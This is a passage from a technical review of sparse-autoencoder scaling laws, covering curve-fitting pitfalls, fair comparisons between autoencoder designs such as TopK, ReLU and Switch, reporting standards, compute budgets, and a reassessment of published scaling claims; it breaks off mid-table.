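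Before fitting, they removed points that contradicted the law. One filter dropped widths at which the error rose, another dropped widths at which the slope was implausible or became steeper with width, and a third dropped sparsities at which the exponent broke the trend in k. The filters kept 193 of 212 points, and most of the removed points were at the two largest widths. They justify the filtering by correctly noting that no law of this form allows such points, but the points are evidence about whether the law is correct. If there were no floor, noise would make the slope steepen about as often as it flattened. Removing only the steepening cases would leave a series that flattens on average, so the fit would include a floor that does not exist. The first filter has the opposite effect, since a rising error would suggest a very high floor. The net effect may be small because few points were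 removed, but fitting the unfiltered data would show how large it is.

They also compared the floor with three rival formulas, and the floor had the lowest AIC at five of the six layers. One rival replaces the floor with a second power law, which needs more constants. With only three widths, the second power law may not improve the fit enough to offset AIC's penalty for the extra constants, so the floor could have the lower AIC even if the rival were true.

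### Exponents and the geometry of a layer

Zaher and colleagues wanted to know why some layers improve faster with width than others. They treated the activations at a layer as points on a curved surface and measured its intrinsic dimension (the number of directions one can move along it), two versions of its curvature, and how much the dimension varies from place to place. Curvature was the best single predictor of the effective exponent, which was lower at more curved layers. It explained 93 percent of the variation in the exponent between layers in the 9B model and 98 percent in the 2B model.

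Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so any quantity that changes smoothly with depth could produce a correlation like this. To test for that, they held out blocks of adjacent layers, dropped the layers next to each block from the training set, and predicted the exponents inside it:

| Predictor | R² on held-out blocks, 2B | R² on held-out blocks, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic function of depth | −0.29 | 0.18 |
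| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A negative R² means that a model predicts worse than the average would. The cubic was the best of the depth-only models, and more flexible ones did worse. A regression trained on one Gemma model also predicted the other's exponents well. However, geometry didn't predict what was left after removing a smooth trend in depth, so its advantage comes from predicting the broad shape of the profile in unseen blocks.

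To separate the effects of dimension and curvature, Zaher and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces at five widths. Dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in the apparent exponent, and curvature explained 9 percent. For the error at the largest width, dimension explained 23 percent and curvature 51 percent. These figures exclude surfaces with six or fewer dimensions, where 32 active latents are enough to follow the curvature, and flat surfaces, which the autoencoders reconstructed almost perfectly. Zaher and colleagues conclude that dimension sets the rate while curvature mostly raises the floor, so curvature predicts Gemma's effective exponent largely through its effect on the floor.

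This mechanism is plausible, and the artificial experiment is good evidence that it can operate, but it's less clear how much of the pattern in Gemma it explains. Zaher and colleagues state that their exponents describe the released autoencoders under their actual training schedule, not a converged series. They argue that this doesn't affect the link with geometry, because that link concerns predicting the measured exponents. Their argument supports the prediction but not the proposed mechanism. If wide dictionaries converge more slowly at curved layers, those layers would show lower exponents and higher fitted floors even if the true floors were equal. The artificial series used the same stopping rule for every width, but it also used the same peak learning rate, so it doesn't fully rule out slower convergence as the cause.

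Their uncertainty estimates have the same limit, because every check reused the same trained autoencoders. Measuring the errors on a different collection of text changed a typical exponent by 0.003 in the 2B model and 0.0045 in the 9B model, and noise of that size barely affected the results. But an excess error of 2 percent at the wider dictionary would shift the exponent by 0.014 in the 2B model, whose widths span only a factor of four. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the wider dictionary had the higher error at k = 50. A wider dictionary can always match a narrower one, so the higher error must come from training, interpolation or evaluation.

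The evidence about the floors comes from how the layers rank. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and dimension have higher fitted floors. Three layers would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, and two independent sets of three would both do so one time in 36. Zaher and colleagues call this suggestive and don't claim that the floor would persist at unlimited width.

### Fitting a new series

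The range of widths matters more than anything done afterwards. Under the GPT-4 law at k = 32, these are the largest bends one could hope to see, measured as the gap between the curve and a straight line joining its ends:

| Range, starting from 16,384 latents | Gap at the middle of the range |
|---|---|
| 8-fold | 0.4% |
| 64-fold | 1.4% |
| 1,024-fold | 3.9% |

When the widths span an eightfold range, a half-percent error at one width can hide the floor or double its apparent effect. Researchers who can't cover a much wider range should report an apparent exponent and the widths used to fit it. Five or more widths are better than three, because three leave no extra data to check the fit.

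The next choice is which loss to minimise. Ordinary least squares on the error itself gives extra weight to narrow dictionaries, so a 1 percent deviation counts about three times as much at 2,048 latents as at 1 million. Least squares on the logarithm of the error gives relative deviations the same weight at every width, which suits a power law better. Zaher and colleagues used this method. A Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large deviations, limits the influence of a single failed run. It doesn't help when errors become steadily more inflated with width, because no single point stands out.

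A numerical search can stop at a poor solution, so it needs several starting points. Zaher and colleagues used eight, including Gao and colleagues' coefficients. For a single curve at fixed k, a simpler method is to fix the exponent, find the best A and B by linear regression, and repeat over a fine grid of exponents. Koriagin and colleagues used the same idea inside their search. This method also shows how well the data determine the exponent. If the residuals are almost equal for exponents from 0.15 to 0.35, the data are consistent with that whole range, and reporting only the best-fitting exponent would hide this uncertainty.

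To put an interval on the result, researchers should first measure how much the error varies between random seeds by training at least a few widths several times, including the widest their compute allows. They can then add random errors of that size to every point, refit a thousand times, and report the spread of the exponent and the floor together. In the three-width example, a standard deviation of 0.5 percent in each error gives the floor a standard deviation of about 0.03, or a sixth of its value. If the series is interpolated, researchers should bootstrap by resampling whole autoencoders and repeating the interpolation each time. Bootstrapping can't reveal undertraining, because undertraining affects every resample.

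Confidence intervals need checking too. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) reconstructed data from a plot in Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study of language models and refitted its formula, which also has a floor and two power-law terms. The published constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly and, unlike the refitted ones, disagreed with the results of the original study's other two methods. Confidence intervals as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but the study had probably used fewer than 500. If researchers published the error of every autoencoder, others could repeat such a check without reading points off a figure.

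The most useful test is to fit the curve without the widest dictionary, then predict that dictionary's error. It must be far enough beyond the others in size for the candidate formulas to give different predictions. In the GPT-4 example at k = 32, a straight line through the points at 16,384 and 131,072 latents is 3 percent below the law at 1 million latents and 10 percent below it at 16.8 million. If the measured error is higher than predicted, the curve may be approaching a floor, or the widest dictionary may be undertrained. Training that dictionary on twice as many tokens helps distinguish the two.

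Candidate formulas should include a power law with no floor, one with a floor, and one in which a second, very slow power law replaces the floor. The slow term is realistic, because when Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gaussian noise, the error fell with an exponent of 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for GPT-2 small. A term with that exponent shrinks by only 8 percent when the width grows eightfold, so it looks constant over most measured ranges even though it has no floor. Five widths are too few for AIC to compare formulas with three or four constants reliably, so held-out prediction is the better way to choose. If several formulas predict the widest dictionary equally well, the paper should report the range of exponents they give.

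The loss floor is the least reliable of the fitted constants. Before interpreting it, researchers should refit the curve without the widest autoencoder, and again after training that autoencoder for longer. If the floor changes substantially in either test, it is a correction that helps the curve fit, and it may reflect faults in training.

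## Comparing two autoencoder designs and reporting the result

A claim that one design scales better than another depends on a small difference between the slopes of their scaling laws, and a problem in training either design can create that difference.

### TopK against ReLU

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained TopK and ReLU autoencoders at several widths on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They found a steeper curve for TopK than for ReLU at 128 active latents, and TopK also had lower error. They don't report either exponent in the text.

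The ReLU errors at an L0 of 128 are interpolated on logarithmic axes. If this introduced a bias, it probably favoured ReLU. In Anthropic's runs on a four-layer transformer, error falls more steeply on those axes as L0 rises, so a straight line between two runs passes below the true curve and understates the error.

The two designs received different tuning:

| | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates tried | Seven, in the sweep for the converged curve | Four, from 0.00005 to 0.0004 |
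| Sparsity | k set directly | Five L1 coefficients |
| Training length | Until convergence | Eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens |
| Remedy for dead latents | Auxiliary loss | Resampling, four times |

The ReLU autoencoders trained on about 51 billion tokens, at least six times what the slowest TopK series in the learning-rate sweep needed, and few of their latents died. Too little training and dead latents are therefore unlikely to explain the flatter ReLU curve.

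The learning rate is a more serious concern. The grid of learning rates for ReLU spans a factor of eight. If the best rate falls as 1/√n for ReLU too, it also changes by a factor of eight over a 64-fold range of widths. If the best rate for the widest ReLU autoencoders was below the grid, their errors were too high and the ReLU curve was too flat.

The ReLU baseline could also have been stronger without further training. Gao and colleagues found that training with a weak penalty and then keeping only the largest activations sometimes works better than reaching the same sparsity with a stronger penalty. In another test, they froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then re-optimised the activation values. The ReLU activations tended to grow, as one would expect if the L1 penalty had shrunk them, and the gap to TopK narrowed but didn't close. The effect on the slope depends on whether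 these corrections get larger with width.

The evidence that TopK has lower error than ReLU is strong. The evidence that it has a steeper slope is weaker, and it comes from one layer at one sparsity, even though the exponent depends on sparsity. The comparison with ReLU also doesn't show that TopK beats every alternative. At 32,768 latents, TopK was only comparable to the Gated design, which decides separately which latents are active and how strongly.

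### An offset or a steeper slope

Suppose neither design has a floor, and their errors are A₁n^(−a₁) for the new design and A₂n^(−a₂) for the old one. To match the new design at width n, the old design needs a width n₂, where

$$\frac{n_2}{n}=\left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/a_2} n^{\,a_1/a_2-1}.$$

If the exponents are equal, this ratio is the same at every width, and the new design has a constant offset. If the new design has the larger exponent, the ratio grows with n.

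In the following invented example, the old design has an exponent of 0.15. The new design starts with 5 percent less error and has an exponent of either 0.15 or 0.17.

| Width, relative to the smallest | Old error | New error, exponent 0.15 | Extra width the old design needs | New error, exponent 0.17 | Extra width the old design needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.380 | 1.4 times | 0.380 | 1.4 times |
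| 16 | 0.264 | 0.251 | 1.4 times | 0.237 | 2.0 times |
| 64 | 0.214 | 0.204 | 1.4 times | 0.187 | 2.5 times |
| 6,400 | 0.107 | 0.102 | 1.4 times | 0.086 | 4.5 times |

The last row extrapolates 100-fold beyond the widest autoencoder trained. Now suppose the designs differ only by the offset, but the old design's widest autoencoder stopped training early and has an error 4 percent too high. A straight line through the old design's end points then has an exponent of 0.141. This undertrained autoencoder alone makes the new design's width saving seem to grow from 1.4 to 1.9 times over the measured range, and to 2.6 times when extrapolated 100-fold.

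If the estimated difference between the exponents is off by 0.01, the predicted ratio of the two designs' errors changes by 4.7 percent after a 100-fold extrapolation, almost as much as the offset.

A floor can also make an offset look like a difference in exponent. If two designs differ only in their floors, the one with the lower floor appears to have the larger exponent.

Research on other neural networks suggests that offsets are more common than changes in exponent. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 study of how error falls with more training data, found that changes such as added depth lowered the curves but might not change their exponents. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that changes in exponents had contributed negligibly to efficiency gains. But *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*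 (2026) reports that enlarging a language model partway through training improved the exponent, and the compute saving rose from 1.09 to 1.16 times. Such a small rise would be hard to detect for autoencoders, because in the invented example a 1 percent error at one width changes the width saving by 7 percent, about as much as the rise.

A simple test is to divide one design's error by the other's at each width and plot the ratio against width on logarithmic axes. A flat line means the errors differ by a constant factor, and a sloping line means the apparent exponents differ. If both designs used the same data, some of the noise cancels in the ratio. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) argues for validating scaling parameters by extrapolation, not only by how well the curve fits. Here that means using the narrower autoencoders to predict the ratio for the widest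 ones.

### What equal treatment requires

Researchers should train both designs on the same activations, in the same order and with the same scaling, and evaluate them on the same held-out tokens. The two designs should also be equally sparse on those tokens, which Koriagin and colleagues' JumpReLU and TopK runs were not.

Autoencoders trained with otherwise identical settings can still differ in sparsity. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, chanind-goodfire trained three JumpReLU autoencoders that differed only in the numerical precision of training, and they ended with 17, 70 and 86 active latents per token (L0). *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial activations with known features, avoids this problem with a controller that adjusts the sparsity penalty during training until L0 reaches a target.

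ReLU has a sparsity penalty to tune and TopK doesn't, so giving both designs the same number of runs doesn't tune them equally. A better standard is that, at every width, each design's best learning rate lies inside its grid, not at an edge, and both grids have the same spacing. Inventors naturally spend more time on their own design, so it helps to publish the settings tried for each.

Dead latents are harder to treat equally, because a remedy made for one design may not suit another. Each design can use its own best remedy, provided that it uses the same one at every width and the paper reports the number of live latents in each autoencoder. If a remedy works with both designs, researchers should also compare the designs with that remedy applied to both, so that they don't credit the design with the remedy's effect.

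Training each design with several seeds shows whether the gap between them exceeds the noise. A few seeds seem to be enough for reconstruction error. When chanind-goodfire ran one configuration twice, explained variance differed by 0.0001, less than 0.1 percent of the remaining error. That is a single pair of runs, but noise of that size would hardly affect a fitted slope.

Researchers must also choose whether to train the designs on equal numbers of tokens or with equal compute. If one design needs less compute per token, the two choices can produce opposite rankings.

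### When width and compute disagree

Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, give a clear example. Their Switch autoencoder divides the dictionary among N smaller autoencoders, called experts, and a router sends each activation to one of them. Only that expert's latents need scores, so for a total width of n and activations with d coordinates, the training operations per token are roughly

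$$\text{TopK: } 12\,n d, \qquad \text{Switch: } \frac{12\,n d}{N}.$$

"Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders" trained Switch and TopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small for about 820 million tokens. In the compute-matched comparison, each Switch expert had 24,576 latents, as many as the whole TopK autoencoder. With eight experts, the Switch autoencoder therefore had 196,608 latents, and it had the lower error. In the width-matched comparison, 24,576 latents were divided among the experts, and TopK had the lower error.

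The scaling curves at k = 32 show the same reversal. Switch autoencoders could often reach the same error as TopK with about a tenth of the compute, but they needed more latents. Mudide and colleagues suggest that the extra latents are needed because different experts have to learn copies of the same feature. Between 5 and 10 percent of Switch latents had a near-duplicate, while no TopK latents did.

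The equal-compute ranking matters to someone who wants the lowest error from a fixed compute budget. If people will inspect or label every latent, the equal-width ranking matters more, since a dictionary eight times as wide takes more work to study.

Mudide and colleagues also report that the gap at equal width shrinks as the autoencoders grow, and suggest that it may be imperceptible at large scale. That is a claim about slopes, and their training setup doesn't establish it. They set learning rates by the 1/√n rule that Gao and colleagues had measured for TopK, without testing whether it suits Switch. They did not use resampling or an auxiliary loss to reduce dead latents. They say the autoencoders compared at equal width were trained to convergence, but they used 820 million tokens, well below the billions that Gao and colleagues needed for some GPT-2 small autoencoders, though Gao and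 colleagues used much larger batches. The gap could therefore be shrinking because the exponents differ, or because the two designs were at different distances from convergence.

The choice of error measure also affects how large the gap looks. At layer 8, with equal width and k = 64, explained variance on the residual stream was 0.989 for TopK and 0.987 for Switch, a loss Mudide and colleagues consider minimal. On MLP outputs it was 0.782 and 0.733, a loss they consider significant. Switch's unexplained variance, though, was about 18 percent higher on the residual stream and 22 percent higher on MLP outputs, so the relative losses may be similar, although rounding makes the residual-stream figure rough.

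*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) also attributes Switch's limits to duplicated features, and proposes sending each activation to two or more experts. That changes the compute per token, so the design would need its own comparisons at equal width and equal compute.

"Equal compute" also needs a definition. Counting operations ignores how efficiently the code runs, while counting GPU hours can favour the design with better code. Gao and colleagues say that a naive implementation can be ten times slower than their optimised one at the largest scales. It seems best to match the number of operations and also report GPU hours.

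### SAEBench's matched suite

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest matched comparisons. They trained seven designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For each combination they targeted six sparsity levels, from 20 to 640 active latents, though designs with a sparsity penalty didn't always reach them. Every autoencoder trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with a batch size of 2,048 and a learning rate of 0.0003.

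This suite is better for ranking designs at one width than for measuring slopes. Under the 1/√n rule, the best learning rate would fall by a factor of four between the narrowest and the widest dictionaries. The token budget was also the same at every width, so compute grew only in proportion to width. Karvonen and colleagues note that wider dictionaries may need more tokens.

Rankings on reconstruction often differed from rankings on other measures. With 65,000 latents on Gemma and an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst reconstruction was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing (which changes the sparsity penalty) and ReLU. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, which lets them learn general and specific features together. Matryoshka came fifth on reconstruction but did best on five of the eight measures in the usual range of sparsity.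 These included sparse probing and absorption, which tests whether general latents fail to activate because a more specific latent has taken over part of their role. ReLU, the worst at reconstruction, was best at detecting a concept with a single latent when L0 exceeded 200.

Greater width generally improved reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every design, but it worsened absorption, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Spurious correlation removal tests whether switching off a few latents removes a bias from a classifier. Most designs got worse on it with width, while Matryoshka generally improved. A design could therefore have the steepest error curve and still produce worse latents as it gets wider.

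Some of these measures are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that scores for spurious correlation removal could fall as an autoencoder trained, which would imply that training makes it worse. He also compared four similar Matryoshka variants, each trained from three seeds. On nine measures, the best variant was different for each seed. None of the other measures separated autoencoders as clearly as reconstruction error did.

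That doesn't explain away Matryoshka's results, because it also led on measures that Chanin didn't find faulty. On the artificial activations of *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, Matryoshka recovered them best despite poor reconstruction. Designs therefore shouldn't be ranked on latent quality by their reconstruction error. Confirming small differences on these benchmarks also requires several seeds.

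### What to report

A paper that compares the scaling of two designs should give at least the following, separately for each design:

| Item | Minimum detail |
|---|---|
| Activations | Subject model, site, text, scaling and excluded tokens |
| Error | Exact formula, evaluation tokens and error of every autoencoder |
| Width and sparsity | Both values for every point, with L0 measured on the evaluation tokens, and any interpolation method |
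| Tuning | Every learning rate and penalty tried at each width, and the ones chosen |
| Training | Token budget, distinct activations, batch size, schedule and numerical precision |
| Matching | Whether the designs had equal width, tokens or compute, and how the authors counted compute |
| Convergence | Change in error after doubling the budget at the largest width |
| Dead latents | Alive count at each width, the tokens checked, and the remedy with its settings |
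| Noise | Number of seeds at each width and the spread between them |
| Fit | Formula, floor, fitted and apparent exponents, with bootstrap intervals |
| Claim | Error ratio at each width, and the predicted and measured ratio at the largest |
| Latent quality | At least one measure besides reconstruction, with its seed noise |

### A comparison that a small laboratory can afford

Suppose the laboratory trains five widths from 4,096 to 262,144 latents, each about 2.8 times as wide as the last, with a constant learning rate. If the token budget grows as n^0.65, compute grows as n^1.65, so each width takes 5.6 times as much compute as the one below it. The table counts compute in units of one run at the largest width:

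| Work for one design | Runs | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| One run at each of five widths | 5 | 1.2 |
| Five learning rates at the first, third and fourth widths | 15 | 1.1 |
| Half and double the predicted rate at the largest width | 2 | 2.0 |
| Continuing the largest run to twice its budget | 1 | 1.0 |
| Two extra seeds at each of the four narrower widths | 8 | 0.4 |
| One extra seed at the largest width | 1 | 1.0 |
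| Total | 32 | 6.7 |

Comparing two designs therefore takes about 13.4 times as much compute as a single run of the largest size. Four billion tokens seems a reasonable starting budget for the largest width. Under the same rule, a dictionary with 16,384 latents gets about 660 million tokens, close to the point where Koriagin and colleagues' narrowest dictionary had almost stopped improving.

For Gemma-2-2B, chanind-goodfire measured 0.18 seconds per step of 4,096 tokens at the largest of these widths, on one H100 GPU at full precision. At that speed, the largest run would take about 48 hours and the whole comparison about 27 days on one GPU. Narrow autoencoders may run less efficiently than this estimate assumes. A design with a sparsity penalty would also need to try about three coefficients for most runs, which could nearly triple its share of the GPU time, so a controller that adjusts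 the coefficient to reach a target L0 is worth implementing.

The first run to cut is the extra seed at the largest width, because seeds seem to change reconstruction error very little. The next reduction is to sweep learning rates at the second width instead of the fourth, since the check at the largest width would still reveal a bad prediction. Together these changes reduce the total for both designs to the equivalent of 9.7 runs at the largest width, or about 20 days.

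If that is still too much, the laboratory should drop the largest width and run the same checks at the next largest. The new largest run takes less than a fifth as much compute, but the widths then span a factor of 23 instead of 64, so the same error at one end shifts the exponent by a third more. The laboratory should cut the doubled budget last, because without it, undertraining can be mistaken for a difference in scaling.

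## Which published scaling claims survive the controls

Six studies supply most of the published evidence on how autoencoders scale. They differ widely in which basic controls they applied:

| Study | Learning rate tuned per width | Convergence tested | Dead latents reported | Sparsity fixed | Error defined | Largest width held out | Seeds repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | not done | not done | done | not done | done | not reported | not reported |
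| Templeton and colleagues | not done | not done | done | not done | done | not reported | not reported |
| Gao and colleagues | done | done | done | done | done | not in the scaling section | not in the scaling section |
| O'Neill and colleagues | not done | not reported | done | done | done | not reported | not reported |
| Zaher and colleagues | not done | not done | not reported | done | done | not done | not done |
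| Koriagin and colleagues | not done | done | not reported | done | done | done | not done |

Some of these entries need qualifying. The two Anthropic studies define the quantity they fit, but that quantity is the whole training loss, not the reconstruction error. The April 2024 figure for dead latents describes the general recipe, not each run in the sweep. Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate at smaller widths and extrapolated it to the largest. Zaher and colleagues matched sparsity by interpolation and had no control over training. Koriagin and colleagues tested convergence by comparing three token budgets and found that their widest dictionary was still improving.

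A missing control makes a claim less certain but doesn't refute it. An untuned learning rate can bend a scaling curve, but only new runs or a reanalysis of the published errors can show whether it bent a particular curve. A retest may also cover only part of a claim. An update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports that, in a replication, TopK autoencoders had clearly lower error than L1-penalised ones at a given sparsity, even though the team had spent less effort optimising the TopK ones. This supports the claim that TopK has lower error, but a comparison of error against sparsity can't show whether TopK's error also has a steeper slope against width.

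### Refitting the text-embedding results

O'Neill and colleagues studied text embeddings, which summarise a whole passage in one vector. They used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 computer science papers into vectors with 1,536 coordinates each. For each field, they trained a separate TopK autoencoder at every combination of five widths, from 3,072 to 12,288 latents, and four values of k (16, 32, 64 and 128), making 40 autoencoders in total.

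Each autoencoder trained for about 13,200 steps on batches of 1,024 embeddings, for a total of 13.5 million embeddings. That is about 50 passes over the astrophysics set or 88 over the computer-science set. The learning rate was always 0.0001, because the researchers had found that changing it made no significant difference to the final error. They fitted a power law with no floor to the results for the five widths at each k.

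Their appendix lists the error of all 40 autoencoders, so anyone can repeat the fits. The refitted exponents below come from least squares on the logarithms, with one standard error based on the scatter around each line:

| k | Astrophysics, published | Astrophysics, refitted | Computer science, published | Computer science, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.01 |
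| 32 | 0.13 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 ± 0.01 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 ± 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.17 ± 0.01 |
| 128 | 0.13 | 0.12 ± 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 ± 0.01 |

The range of 0.12 to 0.18 holds up, though individual exponents move by up to 0.02.

As a held-out test on the same errors, we fit each series to its four narrower widths and predicted the error at 12,288 latents. The prediction was within about 3 percent of the measured error in all eight series. The measured error was higher than predicted in four series and lower in the other four, so the curves show no consistent flattening. The test is weak because the held-out dictionary is only a third wider than the next widest. Over a fourfold range of widths, a floor like the one in the GPT-4 law would bend the curve by much less than the scatter between these runs.

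The learning rate is unlikely to have distorted the exponents much. If the best rate falls as 1/√n, it changes by only a factor of two over these widths. The amount of training data is a bigger concern. The widest dictionary was trained on 22 distinct embeddings per latent in astrophysics and 12 in computer science, whereas Koriagin and colleagues needed more than 1,000 distinct activations per latent at their largest budget. Embeddings of abstracts may need fewer, since they come from a narrow domain.

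But O'Neill and colleagues describe the listed errors as final training metrics, so they were probably measured on abstracts that the autoencoders trained on. After dozens of passes over a small set, a wide dictionary can lower its training error by fitting individual abstracts, which would make the exponent too high for new text. This might be why the smaller computer-science set has the higher exponents, although the two subjects could also differ. Measuring the error on abstracts outside the training set would show whether overfitting explains the higher exponents.

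The firing rates reported for the astrophysics series also seem to conflict with the paper's claim that no latents were dead by the end of training. The appendix gives the average base-10 logarithm of how often each latent fires, which is −6.3 for the widest astrophysics autoencoder at k = 16. A latent that fired on only one of the 272,000 abstracts would have a value of −5.4, so the average can't be −6.3 if every latent fired at least once. O'Neill and colleagues may have measured the firing rates on a smaller sample, in which some rare latents never fired. Even then, the matching computer-science autoencoder averages −3.6, so something differed between the two series, and the astrophysics exponents deserve less weight.

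### Error falls smoothly with width at fixed sparsity

This claim has the best support of the six. In the 40 autoencoders on text embeddings, the error falls in 31 of the 32 steps from one width to the next at the same k. The exception is a rise of 1.5 percent in the astrophysics series at k = 128. Koriagin and colleagues found that the best explained variance increased with every doubling of width at all three token budgets. Both are direct retests, by different groups and on different activations, of what Gao and colleagues found for GPT-2 small and GPT-4.

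Part of the claim is true by construction, since a wider dictionary can always match a narrower one. Measured error sometimes rises with width, but these increases must come from training or measurement. Zaher and colleagues removed 9 of their 212 points because of such increases.

The word "smoothly" is harder to defend. For astrophysics at k = 16, the slopes between successive widths are 0.02, 0.19, 0.17 and 0.05. Single runs are not enough to separate random variation from differences in how well each run trained. A smooth curve describes the overall trend, but the slope between two neighbouring widths may be a poor estimate of it.

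There is less evidence from non-language models. Neither the weather-model study nor Simon and colleagues' work on a protein model fits an exponent, so neither tests whether a scaling law replicates.

### The exponent has a particular value

No published exponent has held up as a general constant. The exponent rose in both direct tests. The apparent exponent doubled when Koriagin and colleagues trained the same dictionaries for longer, and adding a floor to the fit raised the exponents of Zaher and colleagues by more than half at three layers of Gemma 2 2B.

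An exponent can still be a sound result for one recipe, site and formula. The best-controlled exponent is 0.163, derived from the GPT-4 joint law at k = 32, because Gao and colleagues trained to convergence, tuned the learning rate and left few dead latents. But the value depends on a poorly determined floor. Outside groups can't repeat the experiment because GPT-4's activations aren't public. They could run a retest on GPT-2 small, for which OpenAI released its code and a full set of autoencoders.

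The apparent agreement between the text-embedding exponents of 0.12 to 0.18 and GPT-4's means little, because the text-embedding fits have no floor and the GPT-4 fit does. Without a floor, GPT-4's exponent at k = 32 is about 0.09.

### The exponent grows with k

In the GPT-4 joint law, the exponent rises from 0.16 at k = 32 to 0.22 at k = 128. The fitted floor doesn't create this trend. At 65,536 latents, the floor makes up 45 percent of the error at k = 32 and 49 percent at k = 128, so it flattens the k = 128 curve slightly more. Even with the floor included, the apparent exponent rises from 0.09 to 0.11.

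The refitted exponent for the computer-science embeddings follows the same trend. It grows at every step from k = 16 to k = 128, and the total increase of 0.04 is about four times its standard error. The astrophysics exponent rises until k = 64 and then drops by 0.04, which is only about twice the standard error of that difference. The astrophysics series is too scattered to confirm or contradict the trend.

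Undertraining could also produce this trend. O'Neill and colleagues trained every autoencoder for the same number of steps, so the average latent in the widest dictionary learned from about 17,600 examples at k = 16 and 141,000 at k = 128. If the sparser wide dictionaries hadn't finished training, their errors were too high and their curves too flat. The paper reports no convergence test that would rule this out. Dead latents can also raise the errors and flatten the curves.

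Gao and colleagues controlled for both problems, so their result is stronger evidence than the partial confirmation. The exponent probably does grow with k while k is far below the activation dimension. Training a series of dictionary widths at two values of k, with the widest dictionary trained for twice as long at each, would test this directly at a modest scale. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since the GPT-2 small autoencoders hardly improved with width at k = 512.

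### Error follows a power law in compute

Four of the six studies report a law of this kind, but they don't all measure the same thing. The Anthropic sweep and the one by Templeton and colleagues both fitted the training loss at a fixed learning rate. The fixed learning rate is a more serious weakness than the choice of loss. That choice may matter less than it seems, because Anthropic found qualitatively similar results with other weightings of the squared error and the L1 term, and with L0 in place of L1.

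Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error itself and found that a power law with a floor described it well, except for their smallest autoencoders. With the fitted exponent of 0.084, halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 3,800 times as much compute.

The compute law for text embeddings looks like independent support, but it is probably the width law with a different label on the axis. At k = 128, O'Neill and colleagues give

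$$L(C) = 2.80\,C^{-0.13}.$$

One training step for the narrowest autoencoder takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, if we count 12 × n × d operations for each embedding and multiply by the batch size. From that number, the formula gives an error of 0.112, and the measured error for astrophysics is 0.111. The whole training run takes 13,200 times as many operations, for which the formula gives 0.033. With the constants for the other values of k, the formula also comes close to the measured error only when C is the number of operations in a single step.

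Compute per step is proportional to width, so plotting error against compute gives the same exponent as plotting it against width. As expected, the published exponents agree to within 0.01: 0.11, 0.13, 0.16 and 0.13 for compute, and 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.13 for width in astrophysics. These fits therefore don't show how to divide a budget between wider dictionaries and longer training.

The remaining three compute-optimal curves all come from large AI companies, and no outside group retested them in these studies. They can be compared indirectly with the law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to a grid of widths and budgets, which implies a compute exponent of about 0.24 when no activation repeats, almost three times the GPT-4 value. The two exponents come from different models, recipes and formulas, so the gap doesn't show that either is wrong. A power law in compute is reasonable for planning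 runs with the recipe it was measured on, but its exponent shouldn't be carried over to another recipe.

### One law holds across layers

The GPT-4 law comes from a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network. Using it at other layers assumes they have the same constants. Zaher and colleagues tested that assumption on Gemma 2. A scaling law with the same exponent at every layer did far worse than laws in which the exponent varied with the geometry of the activations.

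Their exponents are high near the input, dip in the middle layers, and peak about five sixths of the way through the network. If GPT-4 has a similar profile, its published law comes from a layer where the error falls unusually fast, and would overstate how fast the error falls in the middle layers.

Differences in training could explain some of the variation. Every layer received the same token budget at a given width, although earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed more tokens to converge. If the same were true of Gemma, undertraining would lower the exponents near the input most. But the exponents are high there, so undertraining can't explain them. Slow convergence is harder to rule out as a cause of the low exponents in the middle layers.

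A weaker version of the claim, that all layers follow the same formula with different constants, has some support from the six layers where Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor. The three layers of the 2B model differed mainly in their floors, which would be consistent with a universal exponent and a floor that changes with depth. In the 9B model, however, the fitted exponents also differ, and the lowest is at layer 20, where the activations have the highest intrinsic dimension.

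Koriagin and colleagues ran all their layer tests at one width, so the tests support a common dependence on the amount of distinct data but don't show whether the dependence on width is also common.

### Larger subject models need more latents for the same error

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. They held k at 32 and took activations from the same relative depth in each model. Larger subject models needed wider autoencoders to reach the same normalised error, and their error also fell more slowly as width grew. This suggests that larger models represent more features, but holding k fixed could produce the same result without any new features.

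Suppose a small model has 1,000 orthogonal features, of which 32 are present at a time with equal strength. An autoencoder with 1,000 latents and k = 32 can reconstruct its activations perfectly. Now suppose that a larger model has the same 1,000 features but uses 64 at a time:

| Subject model | Features present at once | k | Latents for perfect reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 32 | 32 | 1,000 |
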